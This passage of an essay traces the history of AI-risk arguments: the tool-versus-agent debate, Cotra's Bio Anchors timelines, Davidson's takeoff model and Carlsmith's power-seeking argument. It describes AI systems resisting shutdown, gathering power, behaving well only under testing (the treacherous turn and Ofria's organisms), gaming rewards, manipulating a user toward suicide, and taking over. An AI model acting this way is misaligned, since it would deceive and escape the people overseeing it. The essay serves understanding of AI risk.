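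The tool would also have to explain its plans. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may not even be able to check that the protein will fold as predicted. They can take the plan on trust or tell the program to prefer plans that people understand, but then it is choosing what to say for its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky used a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that death is certain and near. The patient gives up and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

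Yudkowsky therefore argued that a safe tool would need the same experts as a safe agent. He compared doubting this to thinking that someone who had learned to optimize orange sales could not do the same for bananas. He also argued that tool AI was not so obvious an idea that MIRI had been negligent in not discussing it. The AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not proposed it, and most software acts without a person's approval, as when a car changes its fuel mix.

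Plans are hard to explain, which is a good reason to doubt that tool AI would be safe. The point about experts helps MIRI less, because it shows that somebody should have this expertise, and Karnofsky doubted that MIRI's staff were the right people to provide it.

When a reader suggested that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, Yudkowsky disagreed and allowed that there might be some difference in safety. *Tools versus agents*, another LessWrong post on the question, similarly concludes that a tool would be slightly safer than a free agent "but not by much."

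### The exchange over AIXI

Karnofsky responded in the comments with a more exact proposal. He based it on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, because Yudkowsky had praised it for being unambiguous. Under Karnofsky's proposal, someone with a practical version of AIXI could have it compute the best policy, print that policy in readable form and answer questions about its effects, without including any code to carry the policy out. If the policy looked destructive, they would change the program and try again. They would automate more of the process only after the program had reliably produced safe plans.

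Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could not be used like this. It predicts the ones and zeros arriving from its sensors by combining a huge number of programs that might be producing them. Nobody knows which parts of those programs correspond to a person or a house. So nobody can ask AIXI to improve anything beyond its sensors, and there is no obvious way to put its plans into words.

He thought even a simple question about a plan's effects was hard to answer. Suppose two plans would get his grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. Listing every consequence would take forever, so a machine can report only some of them, and it may leave out the loss of the music if it has no information that the music is valuable.

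Karnofsky accepted that these were real difficulties, but said that programmers overcame them all the time. His example was Google Maps, which doesn't work the way he thinks but still shows him what it recommends and roughly why. Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side treats its favorite comparison as settling the matter. He pointed out that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, combined 107 algorithms, and it would be hard to say why it recommended anything. He invited Karnofsky to train a neural network and then try to find out why it had classified something as it did. Yudkowsky hoped to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers, but he expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total trouble and thought his plans might fail because of it.

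Karnofsky still suspected that the Netflix programmers had good ways to see why their system made its recommendations. He asked MIRI for examples of existing algorithms that had to be proven safe in advance because the tool approach didn't work. Another reader suggested cryptographic software and the space shuttle's navigation code. People do check such programs very carefully before use, but neither is a case where a tool turned out to be impossible.

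### *Superintelligence* and the pull towards agents

In the tenth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a tool as a system not designed to show goal-directed behavior, and argued that it might still be unsafe. A powerful search for plans that score well will find whatever scores highest, including plans its makers would hate, whether or not anyone calls the score a goal. Bostrom also challenged the idea that tools are easier to understand than agents. He thought an explicitly agent-like structure could make a system more predictable, since its designers could keep its values separate from its beliefs.

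This directly answers Karnofsky's comparison with ordinary software. In *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* (2014), an online reading group on the chapter, participants discussed Karnofsky's distinction and Bostrom's together. One participant, who knew Bostrom's earlier work but had not read the book, thought Bostrom had made straw men of tool AI proposals. The participant thought a tool is safe because its makers limit what it can do, whether or not it has goals. For instance, they could give it too little energy to work out how to trick them.

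Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, later wrote an essay on why tools tend to become agents. He argued that an agent is more useful because it doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. He also argued that it can become more intelligent than a tool, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time. People would therefore have strong reasons to turn tools into agents even if they agreed that tools were safer.

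AI agents are now common. They write and run software or use websites with little supervision, and people build them mainly because they are useful. Many are language models, which at first only produced text for people to read. Developers later gave them the means to act. So Karnofsky was right that very capable AI could start out as something like a tool, but he was too confident that tools would remain the normal form.

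### Changes at MIRI

Karnofsky also doubted that MIRI was a competent organization. He complained that it lacked endorsements and had no clear goals by which to judge its progress. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw nothing in their achievements to support this. In 2009 MIRI had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation.

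MIRI's leaders conceded most of this. In his full reply that July, Muehlhauser agreed that MIRI's arguments were often vague and that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He also admitted that its people, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organization.

By MIRI's own account, however, the reforms had begun before Karnofsky's post. Several people now checked its bank accounts regularly. Muehlhauser, whom MIRI had hired in September 2011, said he had solved most problems by reading what experts advised and asking people who had solved them before. When he telephoned MIRI's advisers, most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice. Karnofsky had noticed the new leadership and its monthly progress reports, and expected some improvement. His criticism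 may still have made the reforms more urgent.

Karnofsky had also complained that MIRI's staff spent their time on blog posts and rationality training and did little of the research they were supposed to do. Muehlhauser explained that they had needed to build a movement first, because until recently there had not been enough money or interest for a research team. By the October 2013 meeting with Karnofsky, a record of which Open Philanthropy later published, MIRI was holding technical workshops and writing up open problems. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky credited MIRI with improving, particularly on its earlier lack of focus.

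The two sides still disagreed about the standard MIRI had to meet. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky said that MIRI's purpose was to support experts who could judge any approach to safe AI, and that friendly agents were only one approach. Karnofsky replied that a broader mission called for a more impressive organization. Donors can hold a group with a narrow task to definite results, but they mostly have to trust the people in a group with a broad one.

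In his reply defending MIRI, Muehlhauser included a short case for worrying about AI that did not depend on a sudden takeoff. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome. He had condensed this argument from the outline of a paper he was planning with Shulman, Nick Beckstead and the computer scientist Paul Christiano. Muehlhauser and Beckstead both later joined Open Philanthropy's staff.

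### Why Karnofsky gave the argument less weight

By 2016 Karnofsky still thought that tools had some potential, but he saw a greater risk that nobody would be able to make them work. Reinforcement learning had persuaded him that an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. His 2012 argument had depended on being able to separate out the step that lists the options and scores them for a person to read, and a system trained by reinforcement learning need not have such a step. He had also lost his earlier confidence that people could see how such systems worked, as the users of a tool would need to.

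He had recognized both possibilities earlier but felt they were unlikely. When he says this in his 2016 account, he links to the exchange under Yudkowsky's reply.

Karnofsky also doubted the argument because AI researchers did not seem to use it. He may have given it up a little too readily. Friends of his in technical fields had often found the tool idea intuitive, and a reader commenting on Yudkowsky's reply had named Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins as two people in the field who thought tool AI was the most likely approach.

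The idea of an AI that only advises is older than Karnofsky's post. The post mentions an earlier discussion by Yudkowsky of a machine that just answers questions, where two commenters, Denis Bider and Shane Legg, seemed to have something like a tool in mind. Karnofsky stated the idea precisely and got MIRI to answer it in writing. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Branwen then worked out the case against it in more detail than MIRI had offered before. MIRI quickly conceded that it had been badly run and had explained itself poorly. Four years later, Karnofsky conceded much of the argument about tools. One of his main reasons was the opacity of neural networks, a point Yudkowsky had made to him in 2012.

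## Tracing the funder's timeline and takeoff forecasts to earlier work

In 2016, Karnofsky forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, based on conversations that outsiders could not examine. Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, later wrote a report that set out the reasoning in full and let readers change the numbers. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls working on it mainly between May 2019 and July 2020. She posted it on LessWrong in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, asking for comments and warning that its conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Readers came to call it Bio Anchors.

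The question came from inside Open Philanthropy. Cotra told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she and her colleagues already suspected Karnofsky's 10% was right, and that her focus was loosely on pinning down the case for it. In the opening note to *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) writes that the report grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, though the conclusions are her own. Amodei was also one of the three friends whose work lay behind the 2016 figure, so the report was not a fully independent check on it.

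### How the forecast works

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, then when a developer could afford it. She measured computation in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Better algorithms reduce how much computation a developer needs, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets increase how much they can buy. If a system needs a trillion times more computation than anyone can pay for today, the forecast is how long these trends will take to close the gap. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) explains that this approach treats computing power as a key bottleneck, which gives the forecaster something concrete to measure.

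Nobody knew how much computation a transformative system would need, so Cotra made six guesses based on biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly right. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that even the largest guess was too small.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median operations needed in 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
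| Short horizon | A network somewhat larger than the brain, with feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
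| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The resulting forecast was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors* (2022).

### Brains and computers

People had been basing AI forecasts on the brain's computing power for decades. Cotra told Filan that they estimated how many operations a second a brain performs, followed the falling price of computing, and expected human-level AI when a machine as powerful as a brain cost something like $1,000 or $10,000. She placed this tradition in the 1990s and named the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The roboticist Hans Moravec had published such a forecast in 1988. Bostrom used the same approach in a 1998 paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, to argue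 that superhuman AI would probably arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

One of the earlier thinkers had therefore made a brain-based forecast more than twenty years before Cotra did. That doesn't show that she got the idea from him. When she described the tradition to Filan, she did not mention Bostrom or Moravec, but said that the idea "had been in the water" and that many effective altruists and rationalists had thought about it. She seems to have picked it up as common knowledge in a community she belonged to, rather than from any particular person.

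Cotra relied on a colleague for her estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the evidence in a report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Cotra's central figure can be reconstructed from the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ of them, and each fires about once a second. If a firing counts as one to ten operations, the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Nerve cells may also do something complicated internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer cells than synapses, so each cell would have to do about a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the total much.

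Cotra then assumed that an artificial system would need ten times as much computing power as a brain, because engineers usually do worse than evolution. Part of her evidence came from Christiano, whom Muehlhauser had named in 2012 as a co-author of a planned paper on AI risk. Christiano had briefly compared human inventions with their counterparts in nature and found that the inventions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher who otherwise defended the method thought the evidence for a consistent gap of this kind was very limited and fragile.

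### The cost of evolution

The evolution anchor has a closer precedent among the earlier thinkers. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Bostrom published *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper on what evolution implies about the difficulty of building AI. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers can search more cleverly, so the computation evolution used might be an upper limit on what they will need.

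Cotra estimated how much computation nervous systems had performed over evolutionary history. She took the age of the first nervous systems, about 10¹⁶ seconds, from timetree.org, a database of when species diverged. She took the number of animals alive at any one time from a blog post by Brian Tomasik, who writes about wild animal suffering. Most of our ancestors were probably tiny, so she treated the average one as a nematode, a very small worm that performs perhaps 10,000 operations a second. With 10²¹ of them alive at once, their nervous systems would perform 10²⁵ operations a second, or 10⁴¹ over the whole period.

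Cotra did not cite Shulman and Bostrom in this part of the report, and she left out the complication that their 2012 paper was largely about. Intelligent beings will always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Our existence is therefore weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily, and repeating the process could take far more computation than it took on Earth. Someone working directly from the paper would probably have mentioned this. But Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, and Cotra could easily have met the simpler version of the idea there.

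### Better algorithms

The clearest link to MIRI is in the part of the report that Cotra said she had thought about least, her estimate of how fast researchers reduce the computation that a given task requires. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained a series of image-recognition systems until each matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The newest, from 2019, needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months.

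The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which Katja Grace wrote for MIRI in 2013. In the passage that Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra explained that she had decided not to examine the study in detail because it mostly predated deep learning and its results were hard to convert into the measure she wanted. She relied instead on Christiano, who knew the study and thought it implied a halving time of 13 to 36 months. MIRI's research therefore played a supporting role in the funder's forecast, and Cotra drew on it secondhand.

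Cotra then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found. Researchers had worked directly on the benchmarks in these studies, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative task, and she thought such a task might require advances in several areas at once. Her halving times ranged from two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and she capped the total improvement. Only the longest, for the lifetime anchor, fell outside the range that Christiano read in Grace's study. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that many readers would want to change it.

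### What Cotra added

Earlier forecasters had estimated the cost of a machine that could run a brain, but Cotra told Filan that they had underestimated the cost of finding the program to run on it. She believed hers was the first thorough public treatment of that second cost, though others might have discussed it briefly.

Her main tool was what she called the effective horizon length, the time a system has to act before it gets useful feedback. A language model guesses the next word and gets feedback at once. A system learning the strategy game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it wins or loses, and an animal may live for years before it reproduces or fails to. A system that has to act for longer before each piece of feedback needs more computation to learn from it.

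For the three horizon anchors, the amount of computation is the number of operations the system performs each second, multiplied by the seconds in each horizon and the number of horizons it has to experience. With 10¹⁶ operations a second and a horizon of about 32,000 seconds, or nine hours, Cotra's median of 3 × 10³⁴ implies roughly 10¹⁴ horizons. The number of horizons depends on the size of the network, which she estimated from the largest neural networks of the time. Lengthening the horizon from half a minute to a year raises the median about ten million times. Cotra thought horizon length mattered more than any other number in the model except the brain's computing power.

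Cotra developed this part in conversation too. She had heard three views on how long the horizon would be. The first was that a system would learn nearly everything it needed by predicting what comes next, and would then need little practice at long tasks. The second was that some abilities, such as learning a new skill over several months, would need direct training over long periods, which would account for most of the cost of training. The third was a compromise in which the system would need fewer and fewer lessons at each longer timescale. Cotra began with more sympathy for the second view and ended very unsure. She thought differing intuitions on this question explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

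The weighted combination was also new. To check it, Cotra gave all the anchors equal weight and got a similar median, although the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years changed considerably. She also lowered the probability that very little computation would be enough, because a company could already have paid for that much and presumably would have. David Roodman, an economist who advised Open Philanthropy, reviewed a draft in April 2020 and mainly criticised its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* (2022). His criticism is fair, because averaging six estimates is only useful if at least some of them are relevant.

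Cotra also made Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI more precise. She took a change on the scale of the industrial revolution to mean economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the world economy would double in about two and a half years instead of 25. She released her spreadsheet and code with the report so that readers could enter their own assumptions and get a new date, which none of the older forecasts she described had let them do. In August 2021 Karnofsky explained the method to a general audience in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, and called it the most informative forecast he knew of.

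### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Yudkowsky attacked the report in a long essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He argued that Cotra had used the same trick as Moravec in 1988, taking a quantity from biology and assuming, without good reason, that engineers would need a similar one. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when we can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and machines use their resources so differently that we may learn nothing about one from a figure for the other.

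If Yudkowsky is right, Open Philanthropy did not get its best-known forecast from MIRI, because he founded MIRI and had long rejected the reasoning behind the forecast. The evidence supports him on this point, since none of the people Cotra credited with the brain-based approach was from MIRI, and she got her brain estimate from a colleague. But not all the earlier thinkers shared his view. Bostrom had made a forecast of the same type, and he and Shulman had taken the comparison with evolution seriously.

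Yudkowsky and Cotra also agreed on more than his title suggests. In Alexander's 2022 summary for Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky grudgingly argues from biology himself, saying that Moravec went wrong by ignoring training and that the right comparison for training lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. Those are the two ends of Cotra's range, and she had given Filan much the same explanation of why the older forecasts had failed. She and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether anyone could derive a date from so wide a range.

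Alexander noticed that the failures of past forecasts did not support Yudkowsky's view that Cotra's would prove too late. The old forecasts had put human-level AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030, and those that had failed were too early. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's date was too late because he expected researchers to discover new methods long before the current ones reached her targets.

Karnofsky replied the same month that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions about AI development that the report explicitly did not make. He had also been using the report more loosely than Yudkowsky supposed. He pointed out in Cold Takes that if the trends continued, even the amounts at the high end of Cotra's range would probably become affordable this century, which someone can accept without believing any particular date.

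### Which assumptions held

In February 2026 Alexander revisited the dispute in Astral Codex Ten and judged that most of Cotra's assumptions had held up. AI had improved mainly because developers used more computing power, as she had largely expected, and her estimates of how spending would grow and prices would fall were fairly close. The new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared, but he had been right that 2050 was too late. He had argued for an earlier date because either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime, and deep learning had paid off quickly.

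Alexander attributed most of the error to Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. Drawing on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later version of the model, he reported that better algorithms had tripled the value of each unit of computation every year, while Cotra's forecast implied an annual improvement of about 30%. Total effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold.

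The assumed growth rate can change the forecast by about ten years. Suppose that a transformative system needs about 10³⁵ operations, a little above Cotra's medium-horizon median. That is twelve orders of magnitude more effective computing power than the largest systems of 2020, which used about 10²³ operations. If effective computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains log₁₀ 3.6, or about 0.56, of an order of magnitude annually and reaches that level in about 22 years. At 10.7-fold growth, it gains about 1.03 orders of magnitude a year and takes about 12 years. If we correct only the algorithmic part, growth is about 8.3-fold a year and it takes about 13 years.

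This is a simplification, because growth rates change, Cotra's target was a very wide range of possibilities, and she did not expect algorithms to keep improving without limit. But all three calculations use the same target, so the idea she had inherited, that we can estimate from biology roughly how much computation AI needs, did not determine the answer. Most of the ten-year difference comes from one growth rate.

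Cotra's underestimate of progress came from the available evidence as well as from her own adjustments, because MIRI's study and OpenAI's both pointed to progress that was too slow. Halving the computing requirement every 16 months means an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year, and even the fastest rate that Christiano read in Grace's study, a halving every 13 months, gives only 1.9-fold. A threefold improvement a year requires a halving time of less than eight months. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while there was still much more room for improvement at the frontier.

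Some critics had already identified the forecast for algorithms as a weak point. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on computing power continuing to get cheaper, and added in passing that readers should be wary of the forecast for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such quantities instead of ranges.

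Two parts of Alexander's verdict are open to question. He saw a change in the trend around 2024, when developers began letting models reason for longer before answering, but did not think it was large enough to count as a new paradigm. Somebody more sympathetic to Yudkowsky could reasonably call it the sort of discovery Yudkowsky had in mind. Also, Cotra's horizon measures how long a system waits for feedback during training, but Alexander treated the horizon anchors as claims about how long a task AI can complete. He concluded that the shortest had been ruled out because AI systems were already handling tasks that take people hours. The short-horizon anchor allows that a system that learned mostly from quick feedback might still manage long tasks.

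### From timelines to takeoff

Cotra's model did not account for AI systems speeding up AI research before any of them was transformative. Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, added this effect in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (January 2023). In Davidson's model, AI gradually takes over the work of improving chips and algorithms, and each improvement brings the next one sooner. Alexander describes it as an updated version of Bio Anchors and says the change moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

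Davidson's most direct source was therefore the funder's own earlier work, but I. J. Good had described the feedback loop in 1965. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote a paper for MIRI, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, about how fast such a loop would run. If a machine uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, the process speeds up when each gain makes the next one easier and fades when each gain makes the next one harder. Davidson used his model to give numerical answers to a very similar question.

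Yudkowsky clearly asked the question first, but that similarity does not establish that Davidson took the idea from him. Economists have long built models in which research raises output and a richer economy pays for more research. Davidson knew this work well, and in June 2021 he published a report for Open Philanthropy on whether AI could drive explosive economic growth. Someone who replaced the human researchers in an economist's growth model with AI would arrive at much the same loop without reading anything from MIRI.

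The date of the model also bears on Yudkowsky's later accusations. In his December 2025 post he asked for evidence that people at the funder with shorter timelines had any real power there before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Davidson's report appeared two months after that release, but someone who did much of the engineering for it commented under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the basic model and argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021 at the latest. According to the commenter, Davidson then spent a year adding features, responding to feedback and checking the results, and the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT came out. This account counts against any suspicion that Open Philanthropy held the report back until short timelines were respectable.

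This is one colleague's recollection after four years, but it is specific and fits the team's usual pace of work. If it is right, Yudkowsky's essay, published that December, is unlikely to have given Davidson the idea. The recollection does not meet the test Yudkowsky had set, because a spreadsheet on a researcher's computer shows what someone at the funder was thinking but not whether it affected any decisions.

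### Kokotajlo's debt to Cotra

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected AI to arrive much sooner than Cotra did, says he built on her work. In a comment now attached to the *Draft report on AI timelines*, he called the report the best thing anyone had written about timelines and compared its framework to the models climate scientists use. He thought everyone's forecast should be some variation on that framework. But he also thought Cotra had greatly overestimated how much computation AI would need and might have underestimated how fast the requirement would fall.

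He developed the first of these disagreements in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), where an OOM is an order of magnitude. He asked readers to imagine what researchers could build with the methods of 2020 and a trillion times as much computing power. One of his answers was OmegaStar, a version of the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar enlarged ten million times, to about the size of a human brain. Readers who think such systems would transform the world have to expect transformative AI to need less computing power than Cotra expected. The exercise relies on her way of dividing up the problem, but not on facts about genomes or nematodes.

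A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2025 post recalled a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo argued for ten-year timelines and said he stood on Cotra's shoulders. Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw it that way. A critic replied that his models obviously did not build on hers and that he was giving her credit in a strange way. The critic has a point if Cotra's contribution was her estimate of the computation required, which Kokotajlo replaced. But he kept the comparison between the computation a system requires and what developers can afford. He recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing each number to one he found more plausible, and ending up with a median of about 2030.

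Another reply was that if the same spreadsheet gives 2030 or 2050 equally well, people must be choosing the numbers to fit an intuition they already have. Kokotajlo agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said that his own intuitions played a central part. But he thought that experimenting with Cotra's model had changed them, though he found it hard to say exactly how much.

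## Tracing the funder's argument about AI takeover to earlier work

Cotra's report was about when transformative AI might arrive. Joe Carlsmith, the colleague whose estimate of the brain's computing power she had relied on, asked whether it would be dangerous. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the case for worry into six premises, gave each a probability, and estimated a chance of about 5% that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The work was part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project, though he said that the views were his own. He named his sources in more than 180 footnotes, often where he departed from them, so it is unusually easy to trace what he took from earlier work.

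### The argument before Carlsmith

Omohundro's 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", opened with a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers took special care, he argued, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources, because these actions would help it win. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis of 2012 extended this argument to almost any goal, and in *Superintelligence* he included greater intelligence and better technology among the things an agent would seek. An agent would also protect its goals, because one that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if someone changes its goal.

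Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on AI for a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. He warned that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it might have another use for their atoms. He also thought that a machine able to improve its own design could overtake people suddenly.

*Superintelligence* added the "treacherous turn". A weak AI with harmful goals does best to behave well, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down. Once it is strong enough that they can't, it no longer has that reason, so good behavior in tests is poor evidence of good goals. Carlsmith found a crude parallel in an experiment that Muehlhauser had written up. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms multiplied, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Without any planning, the organisms evolved to stop copying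 themselves whenever they were in the test, so it no longer showed how fast they multiplied outside it.

In the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post announcing his work, Carlsmith summarized Bostrom's book as a chain of claims: superintelligence will come eventually, the takeoff may be fast, a fast takeoff would probably give one system a decisive advantage over everyone else, alignment is hard, and a misaligned system seeks power. Bostrom gave no probabilities for these steps, and Carlsmith pointed out that this leaves readers unsure how likely Bostrom thought disaster was.

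### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
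|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
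| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The chance that all six premises are true is the product of the probabilities:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for routes to disaster that don't fit the premises, such as a system that escapes before anyone decides to use it. He was very unsure of the figure. In the forum discussion, he reported that low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 0.1% to 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that it was now above 10%, but he did not give new figures for the separate premises.

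### Where the premises came from

Carlsmith based the date in the first premise largely on the funder's own research, including Cotra's forecast of a more than 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070. His description of the systems draws more on the earlier thinkers. He called his concept of strategic awareness closely related to one of Yudkowsky's, and he cited an unsigned page that he believed Yudkowsky had written for his account of planning. But he required less of an AI than they had. His systems might be highly capable in only a few fields, while Bostrom's superintelligence greatly exceeds people in virtually every field. He also tried not to rely on the idea that an AI maximizes a utility function, which had been central to MIRI's theory as Karnofsky described it in 2012.

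Carlsmith's second premise returned to the dispute over tool AI, citing Karnofsky's 2012 post on one side and Bostrom and Branwen on the other. Carlsmith mostly agreed that tools would not be enough, but left a 20% chance that collections of narrow, specialized systems would do nearly all the work. Eric Drexler had developed that idea in 2019 at FHI, Bostrom's institute, and Carlsmith also drew on an unpublished list of considerations by Ben Garfinkel, another FHI researcher. Some of the reasons for doubt therefore came from FHI, as did many of the reasons for worry.

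The third premise depends on instrumental convergence, for which Carlsmith cited Bostrom and Omohundro. He treated it as an empirical claim that might turn out false. Training could, for instance, teach a system never to consider plans for gaining power, even if its goals were wrong in other ways. He drew partly on examples from machine learning to explain how goals go wrong. One AI system, rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, learned to drive in circles and keep hitting the same blocks.

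Carlsmith also settled on a weaker standard of safety than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had proposed an "omnipotence test", under which an AI should stay safe even if it suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome it chose. Carlsmith said in the forum discussion that, while working on the report, he realized how much he had been thinking of alignment in roughly these terms. He came to require only that a system not seek power in the situations it actually meets, which developers might achieve by limiting its abilities, its opportunities or how far ahead it plans. He still thought the stricter standard would be very hard to meet, but he was much less sure that the narrower one would be, and this is a large part of why he gave the third premise only 40%.

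The fourth premise draws least on MIRI or Bostrom, because it is mostly about why people would use a dangerous system. Carlsmith imagined that scientists had engineered chimpanzees that were more intelligent than humans and would work for food and entertainment. If the chimps could design a vaccine in a pandemic, win elections or make someone a billion dollars, somebody would put them to work, and rivals who refused would fall behind. He compared this to climate change, where decades of warnings had not been enough.

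Carlsmith made his largest change in the fifth premise. Earlier writers had often conflated five claims about takeoff: that it would be fast, that it would break with past trends, that it would leave one group far ahead, that AI would speed up AI research, and that a single system would repeatedly improve itself. Carlsmith's argument didn't assume any of these, though he thought they could make an important difference. It also didn't require one AI to rule the world. He pointed out that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single person or institution rules the world now.

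Carlsmith had a precedent for this in "What Failure Looks Like", a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. In Christiano's first scenario, people gradually lose control as AI systems pursue easily measured targets that are poor substitutes for what people want. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence and cooperate only while that helps them gain it. Carlsmith cited the second as an example of how many uncoordinated systems can add up to a catastrophe. An important part of the funder's argument therefore came from outside both MIRI and Bostrom's institute, although Christiano had long been in touch with MIRI and was one of Cotra's technical advisers.

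For the sixth premise, Carlsmith took his definition of existential catastrophe from Toby Ord, an FHI philosopher. He doubted, much as Bostrom had, the objection that losing power to very intelligent machines would be no disaster because they would discover the right values for themselves. But he noted that Bostrom had claimed only that intelligence and goals can be combined freely in principle. In practice, high intelligence might still tend to come with certain goals, a point Carlsmith had first heard from the philosopher David Chalmers.

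Carlsmith was cautious about one other inherited argument, that more intelligent AI could dominate people as people dominate less intelligent species. He found it suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will have some say in how AI develops.

Carlsmith thought the existing analysis most like his own was one that the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo wrote in 2020. The earlier thinkers also contributed directly to his work. Yudkowsky, Nate Soares of MIRI, Shulman and Christiano all gave him comments at earlier stages, and Beckstead guided the project. Carlsmith warned readers that the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues who were heavily selected for being worried about it.

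### The dispute over multiplying stages

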